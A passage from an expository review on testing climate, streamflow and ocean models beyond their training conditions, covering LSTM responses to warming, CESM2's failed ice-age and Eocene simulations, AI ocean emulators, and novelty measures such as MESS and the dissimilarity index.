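Martel, Brissette and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the adequacy of traditional hydrological models for climate change impact studies*, came to the opposite conclusion. They compared four process-based models with two LSTMs on 148 catchments (river basins) in north-eastern North America. They trained one LSTM on these catchments only, and the other, the continental LSTM, on these and 1,000 more, many of them further south. Average temperatures range from 0.5 to 11.1 °C in the 148 catchments and from −9.1 to 21.8 °C in the added 1,000.

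Martel and colleagues argue that the continental LSTM can interpolate because it was trained on rivers in climates as warm as the one projected for the study area. A process-based model calibrated on a single cold catchment has to extrapolate. Its users must assume that its settings will still be right when the catchment is 6 °C warmer, but earlier studies found that such settings change with the climate. The LSTM also had the best scores in the test years, with a median NSE of 0.76, compared with 0.63 for the best process-based model.

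They ran response tests with 3 and 6 °C of warming and with 20 per cent more or less precipitation. The continental LSTM lost less annual flow under warming than any of the process-based models, while the regional LSTM lost more. Both LSTMs generally responded less to precipitation, which the researchers expressed as an elasticity:

elasticity = percentage change in streamflow / percentage change in precipitation

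The median elasticity was 1.55 for the continental LSTM, 1.51 for the regional one, and 1.65 to 1.77 for the three best process-based models. In the example basin, 20 per cent more precipitation is an extra 200 mm. Of this, 155 mm reaches the river if the elasticity is 1.55, and 177 mm if it is 1.77.

The response to precipitation, unlike the response to strong warming, can be compared with observations, because wet and dry years have already occurred. Flow records provide estimates for 20 catchments in the region, and three-quarters of these estimates are below 1.5. For the models, 37 per cent of the continental LSTM's values and 48 per cent of the regional LSTM's were below 1.5, compared with only 7 to 23 per cent for the three best process-based models. None of the models matches the observed estimates well, but the LSTMs come closer.

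Martel and colleagues also ran all six models with projections from 22 global climate models that assumed very high emissions. Annual flows changed by similar amounts in the two kinds of model, but the LSTMs gave much larger decreases in autumn. To judge which projections were better, the team used analogue catchments, whose present climate resembles the projected climate of the catchment under study. For each of the 148 catchments and each climate model, they picked the ten best matches among the 1,000 added catchments, based on size, annual averages and the monthly course of temperature and precipitation. They then compared the projected seasonal flow with the average flow observed in those ten. Across the 3,256 cases, the continental LSTM came closest on average and the regional LSTM was second, with small but statistically significant differences.

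However, the continental LSTM had an advantage because it had trained on the catchments that served as analogues. That doesn't explain why the regional LSTM came second, since it had not trained on them. A more basic problem for both networks is that the analogues were selected without considering sunlight, and an analogue that is 6 °C warmer today is probably also sunnier. In the example, the sunnier basin carries 400 mm, so a model that wrongly predicts 400 mm for the warmed basin would match its analogue perfectly. A model can therefore do well on the test by making the error that Wi and Steinschneider found. The lack of a sunlight criterion also casts doubt on the claim that the network interpolates, because its training data may not include a warm catchment with the sunlight of a cool one.

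### Is the yardstick right?

The disagreement is about whether the evaporation formulas in process-based models are good enough to judge a network by. A 20 per cent loss of streamflow is far too large by the Priestley–Taylor formula but unremarkable by the Hamon formula. All four process-based models in Martel's study calculate evaporative demand from temperature, without measured sunlight. These models probably overestimate the loss, so the continental LSTM's smaller predicted loss doesn't show that its prediction was realistic. The LSTM had no direct information about sunlight either, because its only weather inputs were temperature, rain and snow.

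Wi and Steinschneider have the stronger argument about the effect of warming. Evaporation can't exceed what the available energy allows, and several earlier studies found that formulas based on temperature exaggerate the drying of a warmer climate. But the Priestley–Taylor formula is also a simplification. It leaves out wind, for example, and the 2024 test assumed that sunlight would not change. The argument about evaporation also doesn't undermine Martel's finding on precipitation, where the LSTMs were closer to observed rivers.

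The 2024 test also shares a weakness with the warmed-ocean runs. It warms the air but leaves the other weather unchanged, which creates combinations the network has never seen. Wi and Steinschneider recommend repeating the test with climate-model output, in which temperature, humidity and radiation change together. Some unfamiliar combinations will remain even then, because Wi and Steinschneider expect the future to bring more warmth without correspondingly more sunlight.

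Records from rivers that have already warmed could help show whether the LSTM or the process-based models better predict the effect of warming. If the predicted losses are spread evenly over 4 °C, the LSTM predicts a 5 per cent loss of flow per degree, and the process-based models with Priestley–Taylor demand predict about 2 per cent. After 1 °C of warming, the predictions differ by about 3 per cent of the flow. Suppose annual flow still varies by 10 per cent after the effect of precipitation is removed. The difference between two 30-year averages then has an uncertainty of 10 · √(2/30) = 2.6 per cent, which is too large to distinguish the predictions using a single river. A few hundred rivers, equivalent to 20 independent ones, would reduce the uncertainty to 0.6 per cent. Researchers would also need good records of sunlight, because cleaner air has let more of it through in some regions,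 and they would have to exclude rivers affected by new dams or irrigation.

A pseudo-reality experiment could provide an answer sooner. Researchers would train an LSTM on the past streamflow simulated by a physics-based model, then test it on the future streamflow simulated by the same model. This would show whether a network can learn to separate the effects of warmth and sunlight, though the correct loss of streamflow would again depend on how the simulation represents evaporation.

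### A single warm day

Response tests can also follow the effect of one day's weather. Bayati, Ameli and Razavi (2026), in *Interrogating the Functional Realism of Deep Learning Rainfall–Runoff Models*, studied 672 North American catchments where an LSTM had strong predictive skill. They traced how an isolated pulse in precipitation, temperature or evaporative demand changed the network's predicted flow over time. They call a model functionally realistic if these responses agree with plausible mechanisms of streamflow.

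In more than 70 per cent of the catchments fed mainly by rain, a short rise in temperature increased the simulated flow even when no rain fell. In snowy catchments, the network often treated evaporative demand as a driver of snowmelt, which makes little physical sense, although evaporative demand and snowmelt both increase in spring. Bayati and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including misleading seasonal patterns and training on rainy and snowy catchments together. A warm day raises the flow where there is snow to melt, and a network may apply that rule where there is none.

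These results show that a model can have high skill and still respond implausibly in most rain-fed catchments, which makes it harder to dismiss the California result as a peculiarity of 15 basins. They don't show how the network responds to lasting warming, since a model could predict higher flow after one warm day and still predict lower flow over a year.

HydroTuring, a set of 37 tests that Li and colleagues applied to 32 models, includes a warming test. To pass, a model must predict less runoff when the air is 3 °C warmer and more when it is 3 °C cooler, and the change in runoff must be at least a tenth of the change in evaporative demand. The runoff predicted by a published flood-forecasting LSTM always changed in the right direction, but in three of five weather sequences it changed too little. In the sequence reported in detail, runoff fell by 0.088 mm for each extra millimetre of demand,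 compared with 0.20 mm in a simple model that conserves water exactly.

This is the opposite of the error around the Great Lakes, so one can't assume that LSTMs always exaggerate the loss. The test conditions may also have contributed, because the catchment and its weather were invented and Li and colleagues had to derive some of the network's usual inputs from others. They acknowledge that a network may fail such a test because the catchment is unlike anything in its training data. The response also became stronger when they updated the fixed climate description that the network receives for each catchment. Around the Great Lakes, updating those descriptions made the regional networks worse, and the simulated flow increased under warming in 15 to 40 per cent of basins.

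### Building in the water balance

Building physical laws into the network doesn't necessarily correct its response to warming. A mass-conserving LSTM divides all the precipitation it receives between storage, streamflow and a "trash cell" for water that leaves the basin in other ways. It can't create water, but nothing limits how much it sends to the trash cell. In the Great Lakes test, its water losses changed little with the demand formula, and with Priestley–Taylor demand it lost more water than the process-based models did.

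Wi and Steinschneider therefore added a limit:

streamflow = water released to the river + max(0, trash − demand)

If the trash cell receives 5 mm on a day when demand is 3 mm, the extra 2 mm goes back to the river. With this change, the network's losses under warming were close to those of the process-based models for both formulas, and it still predicted flow in unfamiliar basins much better than they did. Its trash-cell water also matched a satellite-based estimate of evaporation about as well as the best process-based models did, although it was not trained on evaporation. The estimate and the models in this comparison all use the Priestley–Taylor formula, so this check is not fully independent.

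The limit makes the network depend on the demand formula, so a network given Hamon demand will reproduce the large losses that formula produces. The limit also assumes that all missing water evaporates, which is wrong where groundwater flows out of the basin or people divert rivers. Strict water accounting can also reduce skill, because rain gauges miss some precipitation and an unconstrained network can learn to compensate.

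Li and colleagues confirmed that conserving water does not guarantee a realistic response. They tested five versions of a mass-conserving network, saved at different stages of training. All five balanced the water budget to within 0.001 per cent of precipitation, yet each failed two to six other tests. In four of them, the same storm produced hardly any more runoff on wet ground than on dry ground, or even less. Process-based models passed only slightly more often than the AI models, with 76 per cent of the tests that could be applied to them against 74 per cent.

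The version of the mass-conserving network saved after 27 rounds of training failed two tests, and the one saved after 2,707 rounds failed six. Li and colleagues suggest that developers use such results alongside skill scores to choose which version to keep. But a model chosen because it passes a published test may still respond poorly to other changes, so Li and colleagues also allow evaluators to add tests that developers can't see.

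## Past climates as tests

In the tests described so far, the right answer for strong warming came from a simulation or from physical reasoning. Models can also be tested against real climate changes in the distant past, some of which were at least as large as those projected for 2100. Researchers run a model with the greenhouse gases, ice sheets, continents and orbit of the period, then compare the simulated temperatures with those inferred from proxies. Proxies are natural records that depend on temperature, such as pollen, the chemistry of fossil shells and the shapes of fossil leaves.

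Simulating a distant past climate comes closer to a true out-of-sample test than simulating recent decades does. A temperature difference of several degrees from today far exceeds internal variability. The climate of a distant period also had thousands of years to adjust to its forcing, whereas today's ocean is still taking up heat. Modelling centres have mostly tuned their models to the present climate, so a good match to an ancient one is less likely to result from tuning.

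Each period tests something different:

| Period | Main differences from the pre-industrial climate | Global temperature | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coldest part of the last ice age, 21,000 years ago | carbon dioxide at 190 parts per million instead of about 285, large ice sheets | about 6 K colder | response to strong cooling |
| Early Eocene, about 50 million years ago | carbon dioxide at four to nine times the pre-industrial level, ice-free poles, different continents | about 14 K warmer | response to strong warming |
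| Mid-Holocene, 6,000 years ago | different orbit, slightly less carbon dioxide | similar | response to sunlight distributed differently over seasons and latitudes |

### An ice age that was far too cold

CESM2 is the second version of the Community Earth System Model, from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR). It reproduced the amount of warming since 1850 and matched many observations better than its predecessor, CESM1. For example, its clouds over the Southern Ocean contained more liquid droplets at temperatures below freezing, as satellites observe. But its equilibrium climate sensitivity was 5.3 K, up from 4.2 K in CESM1, probably in part because of the more realistic clouds. Observations of the present climate weren't enough to determine whether the higher sensitivity was realistic.

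In *Assessment of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity of the Community Earth System Model*, Zhu, Otto-Bliesner and colleagues (2021) used CESM2 to simulate the last ice age. The simulated Earth was more than 11 K colder than before industrialisation, whereas proxies indicate about 6 K. CESM1 had come much closer to the proxy estimate. According to NCAR's *CESM2 Last Glacial Maximum Simulation*, this was a single run of 500 years, but internal variability can't explain an error of 5 K. The team attributed the excess cooling to the way the model's clouds changed how much sunlight the Earth reflected.

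In 2022 the team looked for the formula responsible. They replaced the new cloud formulas in CESM2 with the older ones from CESM1, one at a time, and reran the ice age simulation for 100 model years on a coarser grid. They also calculated each version's climate sensitivity using a simplified ocean. This method gives a higher value for the standard CESM2 than the usual 5.3 K.

| Version of CESM2 | Ice-age cooling after 100 years (K) | Climate sensitivity (K) |
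|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| All atmospheric formulas from CESM1 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| Old formula for turbulence | 8.9 | 6.2 |
| Old formula for cloud microphysics | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| Old formula for ice nucleation | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| New formulas, cap on ice crystals removed | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| New formulas, shorter time step | 8.2 | 4.8 |
| New formulas, both changes | 6.4 | 4.0 |

Cloud microphysics covers how droplets and ice crystals grow, collide and fall, and ice nucleation is how the crystals first form. Restoring the old formula for either one removed most of the excess cooling, while restoring the old turbulence formula made hardly any difference. But the new formulas had a better physical basis, so the team looked for a fault in how the model used them.

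The team found that the developers had not updated a cap on the number of ice crystals in a cloud when they introduced the new nucleation formula. The formula could therefore add ice to a cloud but not more crystals, so the crystals became too large and fell out too quickly. Warming turns cloud ice into droplets, which generally reflect more sunlight and last longer, and this offsets part of the warming. The loss of ice weakens this effect, because less is left to turn into droplets. The team considered this explanation likely but not proven.

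Without the cap, some clouds had about ten times as many ice crystals as observations suggest. Calculating the microphysics every 75 seconds instead of every 600 largely corrected this and reduced the cooling further. *Simulation of the Eocene hothouse climate using CESM2* (Zhu, 2023) summarises the whole repair as one changed line of code and one changed parameter. After minor tuning, the repaired model had a climate sensitivity of 3.9 K. Its simulated ice age was 6.7 K colder than pre-industrial after 500 years and still cooling slightly.

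Both versions reproduced the observed warming since 1850 about equally well. In the repaired model, greenhouse gases cause less warming but aerosols also cause less cooling, so the two changes roughly cancel in the record. The difference between the versions also appears slowly, which helps to hide it. When the team abruptly quadrupled carbon dioxide, they estimated a sensitivity of 3.4 K for the standard model and 3.2 K for the repaired one from the first 20 years, but 5.3 K and 3.9 K from 150 years.

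### A hot climate

CESM2 had already failed in the opposite direction, by simulating an early Eocene at least 6 K warmer than the geological evidence indicates (NCAR, *Simulation of past climate shows recent models may be too sensitive*, 2020). In the simulation, tropical land exceeded 55 °C, too hot for photosynthesis, but fossils show that rainforests grew there.

In *Modeling Past Hothouse Climates as a Means for Assessing Earth System Models*, Zhu, Poulsen and Otto-Bliesner (2024) compared three generations of the model under the same Eocene conditions. They estimated a global temperature of 28.3 ± 2.5 °C from proxies. The sensitivities below again come from runs with a simplified ocean.

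| Model | Climate sensitivity (K) | Eocene with 3 times pre-industrial CO₂ | Eocene with 6 times pre-industrial CO₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCSM4 (before CESM1) | 3.2 | 20.3 °C | 23.8 °C |
| CESM1 | 4.2 | 24.9 °C | 29.9 °C |
| CESM2 | 6.1 | 32.5 °C | no stable climate |

CESM2 was too hot even with less carbon dioxide than the proxies indicate. At four times the pre-industrial level, it kept warming until it crashed. The real climate did not do this, even during a still hotter episode of the Eocene, when the temperature was about 34 °C. CCSM4 was about 4.5 °C too cold, so the test can also count against a model that responds too weakly.

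Extreme warmth also exposes differences in parts of a model that seem to work well in today's climate. Zhu, Poulsen and Otto-Bliesner simulated the Eocene with three codes for calculating radiation. The codes gave similar pre-industrial climates, but after 400 years of the Eocene simulations, global temperatures differed by about 5 °C and the gap was on course to reach as much as 10 °C. One of the codes looks up how strongly gases absorb radiation in a table that covers too narrow a temperature range for a hothouse climate.

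### From a failed ice age to a wrong projection

The excess cooling shows that CESM2 projects too much future warming only if the proxies are right, the forcing is known, and feedbacks in a cold climate resemble those in a warm one. (A feedback is a change, such as melting snow, that amplifies or dampens the original warming or cooling.)

Errors in proxy data have misled modellers before. Early measurements of oxygen in fossil shells suggested that tropical seas in the Eocene were no warmer than today's, which was difficult to reproduce in models along with warm poles. Better-preserved shells and other methods later raised the estimate to 33–37 °C, which removed part of the mismatch. Reconstructions of ice-age temperatures also differ substantially, and there are few data from the tropical Pacific, where the temperature pattern strongly affects clouds elsewhere.

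But the proxies would have to be very wrong for CESM2's simulations of these climates to be right. The reconstruction that the team used in 2022 puts the ice-age cooling between 4.4 and 6.8 K with 95 per cent confidence. CESM2's cooling of 11 K differs from the central estimate by more than four times the margin of error. The Eocene proxies, which differ in kind and age from the ice-age ones, would also have to underestimate how much warmer the climate was than today's. Errors in proxies matter more when choosing between a sensitivity of 3 K and one of 4 K.

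The forcing is also uncertain. Air trapped in ice cores records the greenhouse gases of the ice age well, but estimates of how much the period's extra dust affected the climate vary widely, and the height of the ice sheets is uncertain. The CESM2 runs left out the extra dust and kept the pre-industrial plant cover. Letting the vegetation respond would not have made the runs warmer, because it added more than 1 K of cooling in a test with the repaired model.

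A rough calculation shows how large an error in the forcing would have to be. *Sensitivity to Glacial Forcing in the CCSM4* puts the ice-age forcing at −6.2 W/m². If cooling is proportional to forcing, CESM2 would cool by 6 K instead of 11 K with a forcing of

6.2 · 6/11 = 3.4 W/m²

The drop in carbon dioxide alone accounts for about 2.2 W/m² of that. The ice sheets, the other greenhouse gases and everything else would together have to contribute only 1.2 W/m² instead of 4. Also, the same model cooled much less under the same ice-age conditions when it used CESM1's atmospheric formulas, so the formulas must cause the difference between the versions.

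The forcing is much less certain in the Eocene. Estimates of carbon dioxide range from four to nine times the pre-industrial level, a span of more than a doubling. This makes the period a poor guide to the exact climate sensitivity, though CESM2 fails at every level in the range.

The assumption about feedbacks is the weakest. Cooper, Armour and colleagues found in *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates* that the climate responds more strongly to ice-age forcing than to greenhouse gases today. The ice sheets concentrated the cooling outside the tropics, where feedbacks amplify it more. Applying the ice age's sensitivity directly to future warming would therefore give too high an estimate.

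This doesn't account for CESM2's excessive cooling, because its simulation included the ice sheets and should have reproduced their effect. Among the 2022 versions, those that cooled too much in the ice age mostly also warmed too much. The correlation between ice-age temperature change and climate sensitivity was −0.93, so versions with colder ice ages were generally more sensitive to carbon dioxide. In CCSM4, the ice-age simulation also implied a sensitivity of 3.1 K, comparable to the result from quadrupling carbon dioxide.

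However, these models are all closely related. Across models from different centres, Zhu, Poulsen and Otto-Bliesner found no correlation between sensitivity and Eocene temperature once they left out the three NCAR models, and they report that earlier work found none for the ice age either. One reason may be that few highly sensitive models have taken part. As of 2022, the models with published ice-age simulations in the latest comparison had sensitivities of only 2.1 to 3.6 K, apart from CESM2. Several centres with more sensitive models had delayed or abandoned the experiment because of problems running it.

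The Eocene runs provide more direct evidence that cold and hot climates test different parts of a model. The turbulence formula, which had barely affected the ice age runs, mattered most in the Eocene runs. Microphysics and ice nucleation mattered less, because a hot climate has far fewer clouds that contain both ice and liquid. Sensitivity also rose as the climate warmed, increasing in CESM2 from 5.0 K to 10.6 K between global temperatures of about 21 and 26 °C.

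The ice age and the hot period together make a stronger case against CESM2's high sensitivity than either does alone. The model cooled too much in the ice age and warmed too much in the hot period, and the climate of 2100 lies between them. If a model failed only in the ice age, its fault might matter little in a warmer world.

### Tuning to the past

The ice age was an independent test of CESM2 in 2021, but it no longer is for the repaired version, because the team chose the repairs by how well they reproduced the ice age. The repairs still have some independent support, because the cap on ice crystals was a mistake by any standard and shortening the time step below 75 seconds barely changed the result. But matching the ice age only narrowed the choice of version. Four of the versions in the 2022 table cooled by 5.9 to 6.4 K, close to the proxies, and their sensitivities ranged from 3.7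 to 4.3 K.

Modellers can keep a test partly independent by tuning to one period and testing on another. Zhu tried this by running the repaired CESM2 under Eocene conditions, and judged the result better but "not good enough". A new radiation code did not stop the runaway warming either, but increasing one parameter in the turbulence formula by 20 per cent did, probably because this kept low clouds from disappearing too quickly as the climate warmed.

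With this change and some minor tuning, CESM2 matched both periods and had a sensitivity of 3.0 K. The failed Eocene test had revealed a fault that the ice age test had not. But the final match is weaker evidence, because the team made the last adjustment to obtain it. CESM1, with a sensitivity of 4.2 K, also matches the Eocene, while CCSM4, with 3.2 K, is too cold. The Eocene test can therefore show that a model behaves wrongly in a hot climate, but it can't determine the model's sensitivity in today's climate. A fresh test of the new version would need another period, such as the Pliocene about 3 million years ago, when carbon dioxide was close to today's level.

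The model's developers have since begun using the ice age to test the model during development. Zhu, Otto-Bliesner and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Past Climates with CESM3-MOM6*, describe using it to assess the sensitivity of the next version, CESM3. In slides, the developers call the simulated ice age "very likely realistic" and much warmer than in CESM2 (CESM, 2025). Testing during development can prevent a repeat of CESM2's error. But if the developers change the model whenever the ice age looks wrong, a good match in the finished version will be partly built in, as it is for twentieth-century warming.

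### An AI ocean with a different orbit

Subel and Zanna (2026), in *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, used a past climate to test AI emulators of the ocean. They trained a neural network on about 290 years of a CESM2 control simulation, in which greenhouse gases, aerosols and Earth's orbit stay at pre-industrial values. Each month the network takes as input the ocean's temperature and salinity, the heat entering at the surface, the force of the wind and the incoming sunlight, and it predicts the next month's temperature and salinity. Subel and Zanna then ran it with surface conditions from CESM2's simulation of the mid-Holocene.

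This pseudo-reality experiment compares results with CESM2's own simulation of the mid-Holocene ocean rather than with proxy records, so CESM2's excessive climate sensitivity doesn't affect the comparison.

They chose the mid-Holocene because it changes the forcing without taking the ocean far outside the training range. In every region they examined, at most 0.01 per cent of mid-Holocene temperatures and salinities in the upper 1,000 metres lay outside the range of the control simulation. In a CESM2 run with rising carbon dioxide, the share reached 0.7 per cent around the time carbon dioxide had doubled. An emulator may fail in a warming run because its training data included no water that warm, whereas a failure in the mid-Holocene is more likely to mean that it has not learned how the ocean responds to forcing. These shares count one variable at a time, so values within the training range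 could still occur in combinations absent from the training data.

Subel and Zanna measured how well the emulator reproduced the pattern of the response by its correlation with CESM2's response, and how well it reproduced the strength by

amplitude ratio = spatial spread of the emulator's response / spatial spread of CESM2's response

A ratio of 1 means that the two are equally strong.

| Response of the emulator trained on the control climate | Correlation | Amplitude ratio |
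|---|---|---|
| Change in the Pacific's seasonal cycle, top 500 m | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Long-term temperature change, tropical Pacific, top 1,000 m | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Long-term temperature change, whole Pacific, top 1,000 m | 0.44 | 0.62 |

The emulator reproduced much of the large-scale pattern, but its response was too weak. An ordinary test would have missed this weak response. Subel and Zanna ran this emulator in the control climate and a second emulator, trained on the mid-Holocene, in the mid-Holocene climate. The seasonal difference between the two runs had an amplitude ratio of 1.03.

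The emulator did much worse at greater depths. The correlation for long-term temperature change across the world's oceans was 0.37 in the top 200 metres and 0.01 between 200 and 1,000 metres. In CESM2, the ocean interior slowly cools as small changes accumulate, and the emulator failed to reproduce this. Running it for longer would probably not help, because its scores levelled off after about 75 years. Subel and Zanna didn't assess the response below 1,000 metres, because emulating slow trends in the deep ocean is still an unsolved problem.

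Some of the success near the surface came from the emulator's inputs. The heat flux in CESM2 depends partly on sea temperature, so it contains information about how the ocean responded. To see how much this helped, Subel and Zanna trained a network with the same design that received only the surface conditions, not the ocean's previous state. In the tropical Pacific, its correlation for long-term change was 0.77, higher than the emulator's 0.64. But its correlation for the change in the seasonal cycle was only 0.27, and its long-term response was weaker and shallower than the emulator's. The emulator had therefore learned something about how the ocean works, though less than the surface pattern suggests.

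Further training did not reliably improve the emulators' response to another climate's forcing. Subel and Zanna trained two emulators on the control climate and two on the mid-Holocene, and saved versions of each at different stages of training. Most versions had similar errors in their training climate, between 0.18 and 0.36 °C, but they differed greatly in how well they responded to the other climate's forcing. Versions with lower errors in their training climate did not reliably respond better, and sometimes responded worse.

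The two emulators trained on the control climate got worse with further training. For roughly the first 50 passes through the training data, their correlations for the Pacific were between 0.44 and 0.70, but they later fell to averages of 0.21 and 0.12. In the Atlantic, the correlations fell to about zero. Developers commonly keep the version with the lowest error on held-out data from the training climate, which does not protect against this decline.

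Subel and Zanna noticed the decline only by looking at the mid-Holocene response, and then reported results from an earlier version of the control-trained emulator. They did not pick the best-scoring version, and the main patterns held across the earlier ones. But they still used the mid-Holocene both to help choose the emulator and to test it, so an independent estimate of its skill would require a climate they had not used to choose it.

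## Measuring how far a projection leaves the training data

The tests so far score models under conditions that stand in for the future. One can also examine the projection itself by measuring the novelty of its inputs, or how much they differ from the training data. Measuring novelty doesn't require knowing the right answer. For a streamflow projection for 2090, one needs only the simulated weather of 2090 and the weather in the training data.

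Novelty is measured on a model's inputs and error on its outputs, so either can occur without the other. A model that fits a straight line may predict well far outside its training data if the true relationship is also straight. In the Colorado mountains, the anomaly version of quantile mapping moved future temperatures back into their past range but still failed because the snow had disappeared.

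An input can be novel because one variable is outside its past range, or because its values, each within range, have never occurred together.

### One variable at a time

Elith, Kearney and Phillips (2010), in *The art of modelling range-shifting species*, introduced the multivariate environmental similarity surface (MESS) to map where a species model has to extrapolate. It scores each variable separately. Let p be the variable's value at the new point, min and max its lowest and highest values in the training data, and f the percentage of training points with a lower value. The similarity for that variable is

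100 · (p − min) / (max − min) if f = 0

2 · f if f is above 0 and at most 50

2 · (100 − f) if f is above 50 and below 100

100 · (max − p) / (max − min) if f = 100

The MESS value of the point is the lowest similarity among its variables. It is negative if at least one variable is outside its training range.

Researchers sometimes mistake a measure of how novel conditions are for a prediction of how a species will fare in them. A negative value from this formula means only that the reference data contain no such conditions, and a species might thrive in them. *Projected distribution patterns of Alpinia officinarum in China under future climate scenarios*, a study of a plant in the ginger family, uses the formula but takes a negative value to mean that conditions are beyond what the species can adapt to. *Assessing the Potential Distribution of Eriocheir sinensis Under Climate Change*, a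 2026 study of the Chinese mitten crab, more carefully interprets a value of zero or more as showing that no variable exceeds its own range.

Such a value doesn't rule out a new combination. Elith and colleagues point out that MESS can't detect changed correlations between variables, which make the predictions of most models unreliable.

### Distance to the nearest training point

Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space*, proposed a measure that does respond to new combinations. They define a model's area of applicability as the area where its cross-validation error should hold on average. To find it, they first put all variables on a common scale:

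scaled value = w · (value − training average) / training standard deviation

The weight w is the variable's importance in the fitted model, so differences in a variable that the model hardly uses count for little. The distance between two points a and b is then

d(a, b) = √(Σ (scaled difference in each variable)²)

and the dissimilarity index of a new point is

DI = distance to the nearest training point / average distance between all pairs of training points

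The last step sets a threshold by calculating the same index for each training point, using only training points from other cross-validation folds. The threshold is the highest of these values after removing outliers (values more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the 75th percentile). A new point beyond the threshold is farther from the training data than the held-out points were, excluding outliers, so the cross-validation error is not a reliable estimate of the model's error at that point.

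Suppose an ecologist trains a model on five places, with average summer temperatures of 14, 16, 18, 20 and 22 °C and monthly summer rainfall of 100, 90, 80, 70 and 60 mm, so warmer places are always drier. Both variables have the same weight, and cross-validation leaves out one place at a time. The distance from each place to its nearest neighbour is half the average distance between places, so the threshold is 0.5.

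| New place | MESS | Dissimilarity index | Within the area of applicability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 °C, 75 mm | 80 | 0.25 | yes |
| 23 °C, 55 mm | −12.5 | 0.25 | yes |
| 22 °C, 100 mm | 40 | 1.0 | no |

The measures disagree about the last two places. The second is hotter and drier than any training place, so its MESS value is negative, but it is very similar to the hottest training place. The third has a temperature and rainfall that are each within the training range, but no training place is both so hot and so wet.

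### Whether novelty predicts error

In a preprint of their paper, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) tested the idea on 972 simulated mapping tasks for Europe, where they knew the true value everywhere. They trained random forests on 25 to 100 points and used a slightly different threshold, the 95th percentile of the training points' index. On average, the error inside the area of applicability matched the cross-validation error, but the error outside was much larger. In one task, with true values between 0 and 1, the root-mean-square error was 0.08 in cross-validation, 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside.

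In that task, the index had a correlation of 0.71 with the size of the error. The spread among the predictions of a forest's trees, a common measure of uncertainty, showed a different pattern from the errors. This makes sense because every tree's predictions level off beyond the training data, so they can be close together but wrong.

The simulations were a favourable case because the true values depended only on climate variables used as model inputs. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker link between novelty and error where the inputs explain less of the outcome.

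In a harder test on real forests, *A Test of Species Distribution Model Transferability Across Environmental and Geographic Space* (2021) used survey plots in the western United States to evaluate 11 types of model for 108 tree species. The researchers divided the region into four quadrants for each species, fitted the models in one quadrant and tested them in the opposite one. They grouped the test plots by how far their climate was, across 19 variables, from the average climate of the training plots.

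Performance fell with climatic distance, both by AUC and by the share of correct predictions. With geographic distance, only the AUC fell significantly. But the analysis of climatic distance had more than 15,000 data points, so even a weak relationship could be statistically significant. For many of the common model types, about 30 per cent of the predictions for the opposite quadrant were worse than random. The test was severe, since a single quadrant often contains only part of the climate in which a species lives.

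Generalised additive models, which fit a smooth curve to each variable, did best in unfamiliar climates when averaged over all the scores. But their performance also fell especially steeply as the climate became more different from the training climate. The model that does best in moderately unfamiliar climates may therefore not do best in the even less familiar climates of 2100.

Novelty also doesn't indicate which of several models to trust. Elith and colleagues fitted 24 models of the cane toad's distribution in Australia and applied them to a climate 2.8 to 5.4 °C warmer. No observations exist for that climate, so they compared the results with a model based on the toad's physiology. Two of the models used the same method and data but differed in how smooth their fitted curves were:

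| | Standard curves | Smoother curves |
|---|---|---|
| AUC in cross-validation | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Correlation with the physiological model today | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Correlation with the physiological model in the warmer climate | 0.30 | 0.78 |

The physiological model may itself be wrong about the future, but the two models were nearly equivalent for the current climate and gave very different maps for the warmer one. Because both used the same future inputs, a novelty map could have shown where they were extrapolating but not which one to prefer.

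Meyer and Pebesma also proposed estimating the expected error from novelty. They group the training points into increasingly different clusters, hold out one cluster at a time, and fit a curve that relates the error to the dissimilarity index. This works only up to the largest dissimilarity in the training data. To estimate errors under strong warming, a user would have to extrapolate the error curve as well as the model.

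### Switching off a learned correction

A climate model can also measure novelty while it runs. Sanford, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection*, worked with a hybrid model in which a neural network corrects a physics-based atmosphere with a grid spacing of about 200 km. The network had learned which adjustments would keep the coarse model close to a much finer simulation. For each column of air x, the hybrid calculates

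rate of change of x = physics(x) + η(x) · correction(x)

The novelty detector η is 1 if the column resembles the training data and 0 if it doesn't, so the model uses physics alone in unfamiliar conditions. This helps because a poor correction from the network can push the simulated air into a state unlike its training data, where the next correction may be worse.

Sanford and colleagues compared two kinds of detector. The simpler one checks whether the value at each of 79 heights is within its training range. The other, a one-class support vector machine, adds up the column's similarity to a selection of training columns xᵢ:

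score = Σ αᵢ · exp(−γ · |x − xᵢ|²)

The weights αᵢ come from training, and γ determines how quickly similarity decreases with distance. A column counts as novel if its score is below a cutoff.

At first the detector seemed to prevent crashes, because a simulation with wind corrections failed after 38 days without it. The team later discovered that their software had applied those corrections upside down, with the correction for the lowest level at the top of the atmosphere. The detector had been limiting the effects of this error, and once the team fixed the error, the simulations ran without crashing even without a detector.

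It remained useful after the model was corrected. The table gives root-mean-square errors in one-year averages. The corrected model's errors are averages over four networks trained from different random starting values.

| | Physics only | With corrections | With corrections and detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature about 12 km up (K) | 2.48 | 3.30 | 1.24 |
| Temperature about 1.5 km up (K) | 2.09 | 1.31 | 1.30 |
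| Precipitation (mm per day) | 1.78 | 1.40 | 1.29 |
| Water vapour in the column (kg/m²) | 2.79 | 3.40 | 2.38 |

This detector used temperature and humidity and switched off the correction in about 21 per cent of columns. A range check on temperature alone switched it off in only 0.6 per cent and made little difference. A support vector machine that used only temperature also made little difference, so the choice of variables mattered as well as the type of detector.

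These simulations covered a single year of the present climate. In a warmer climate, the detector would probably switch off the correction more often. Although this fallback can make each simulation more reliable, it could distort the difference between the present and future simulations, which is the climate-change signal. Suppose the physics-based model is 2 K too cold and the correction removes this error wherever it is active. If the correction is active everywhere today but in only half of all columns in a warmer climate, the simulated future climate will be 1 K too cold on average, and the model will underestimate the warming by 1 K.

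### Inputs that stay familiar

Choosing inputs whose distribution changes little with warming reduces how far a projection leaves the training data. *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* rescales its inputs for this reason, for example by replacing specific humidity (the grams of water vapour in a kilogram of air) with relative humidity.

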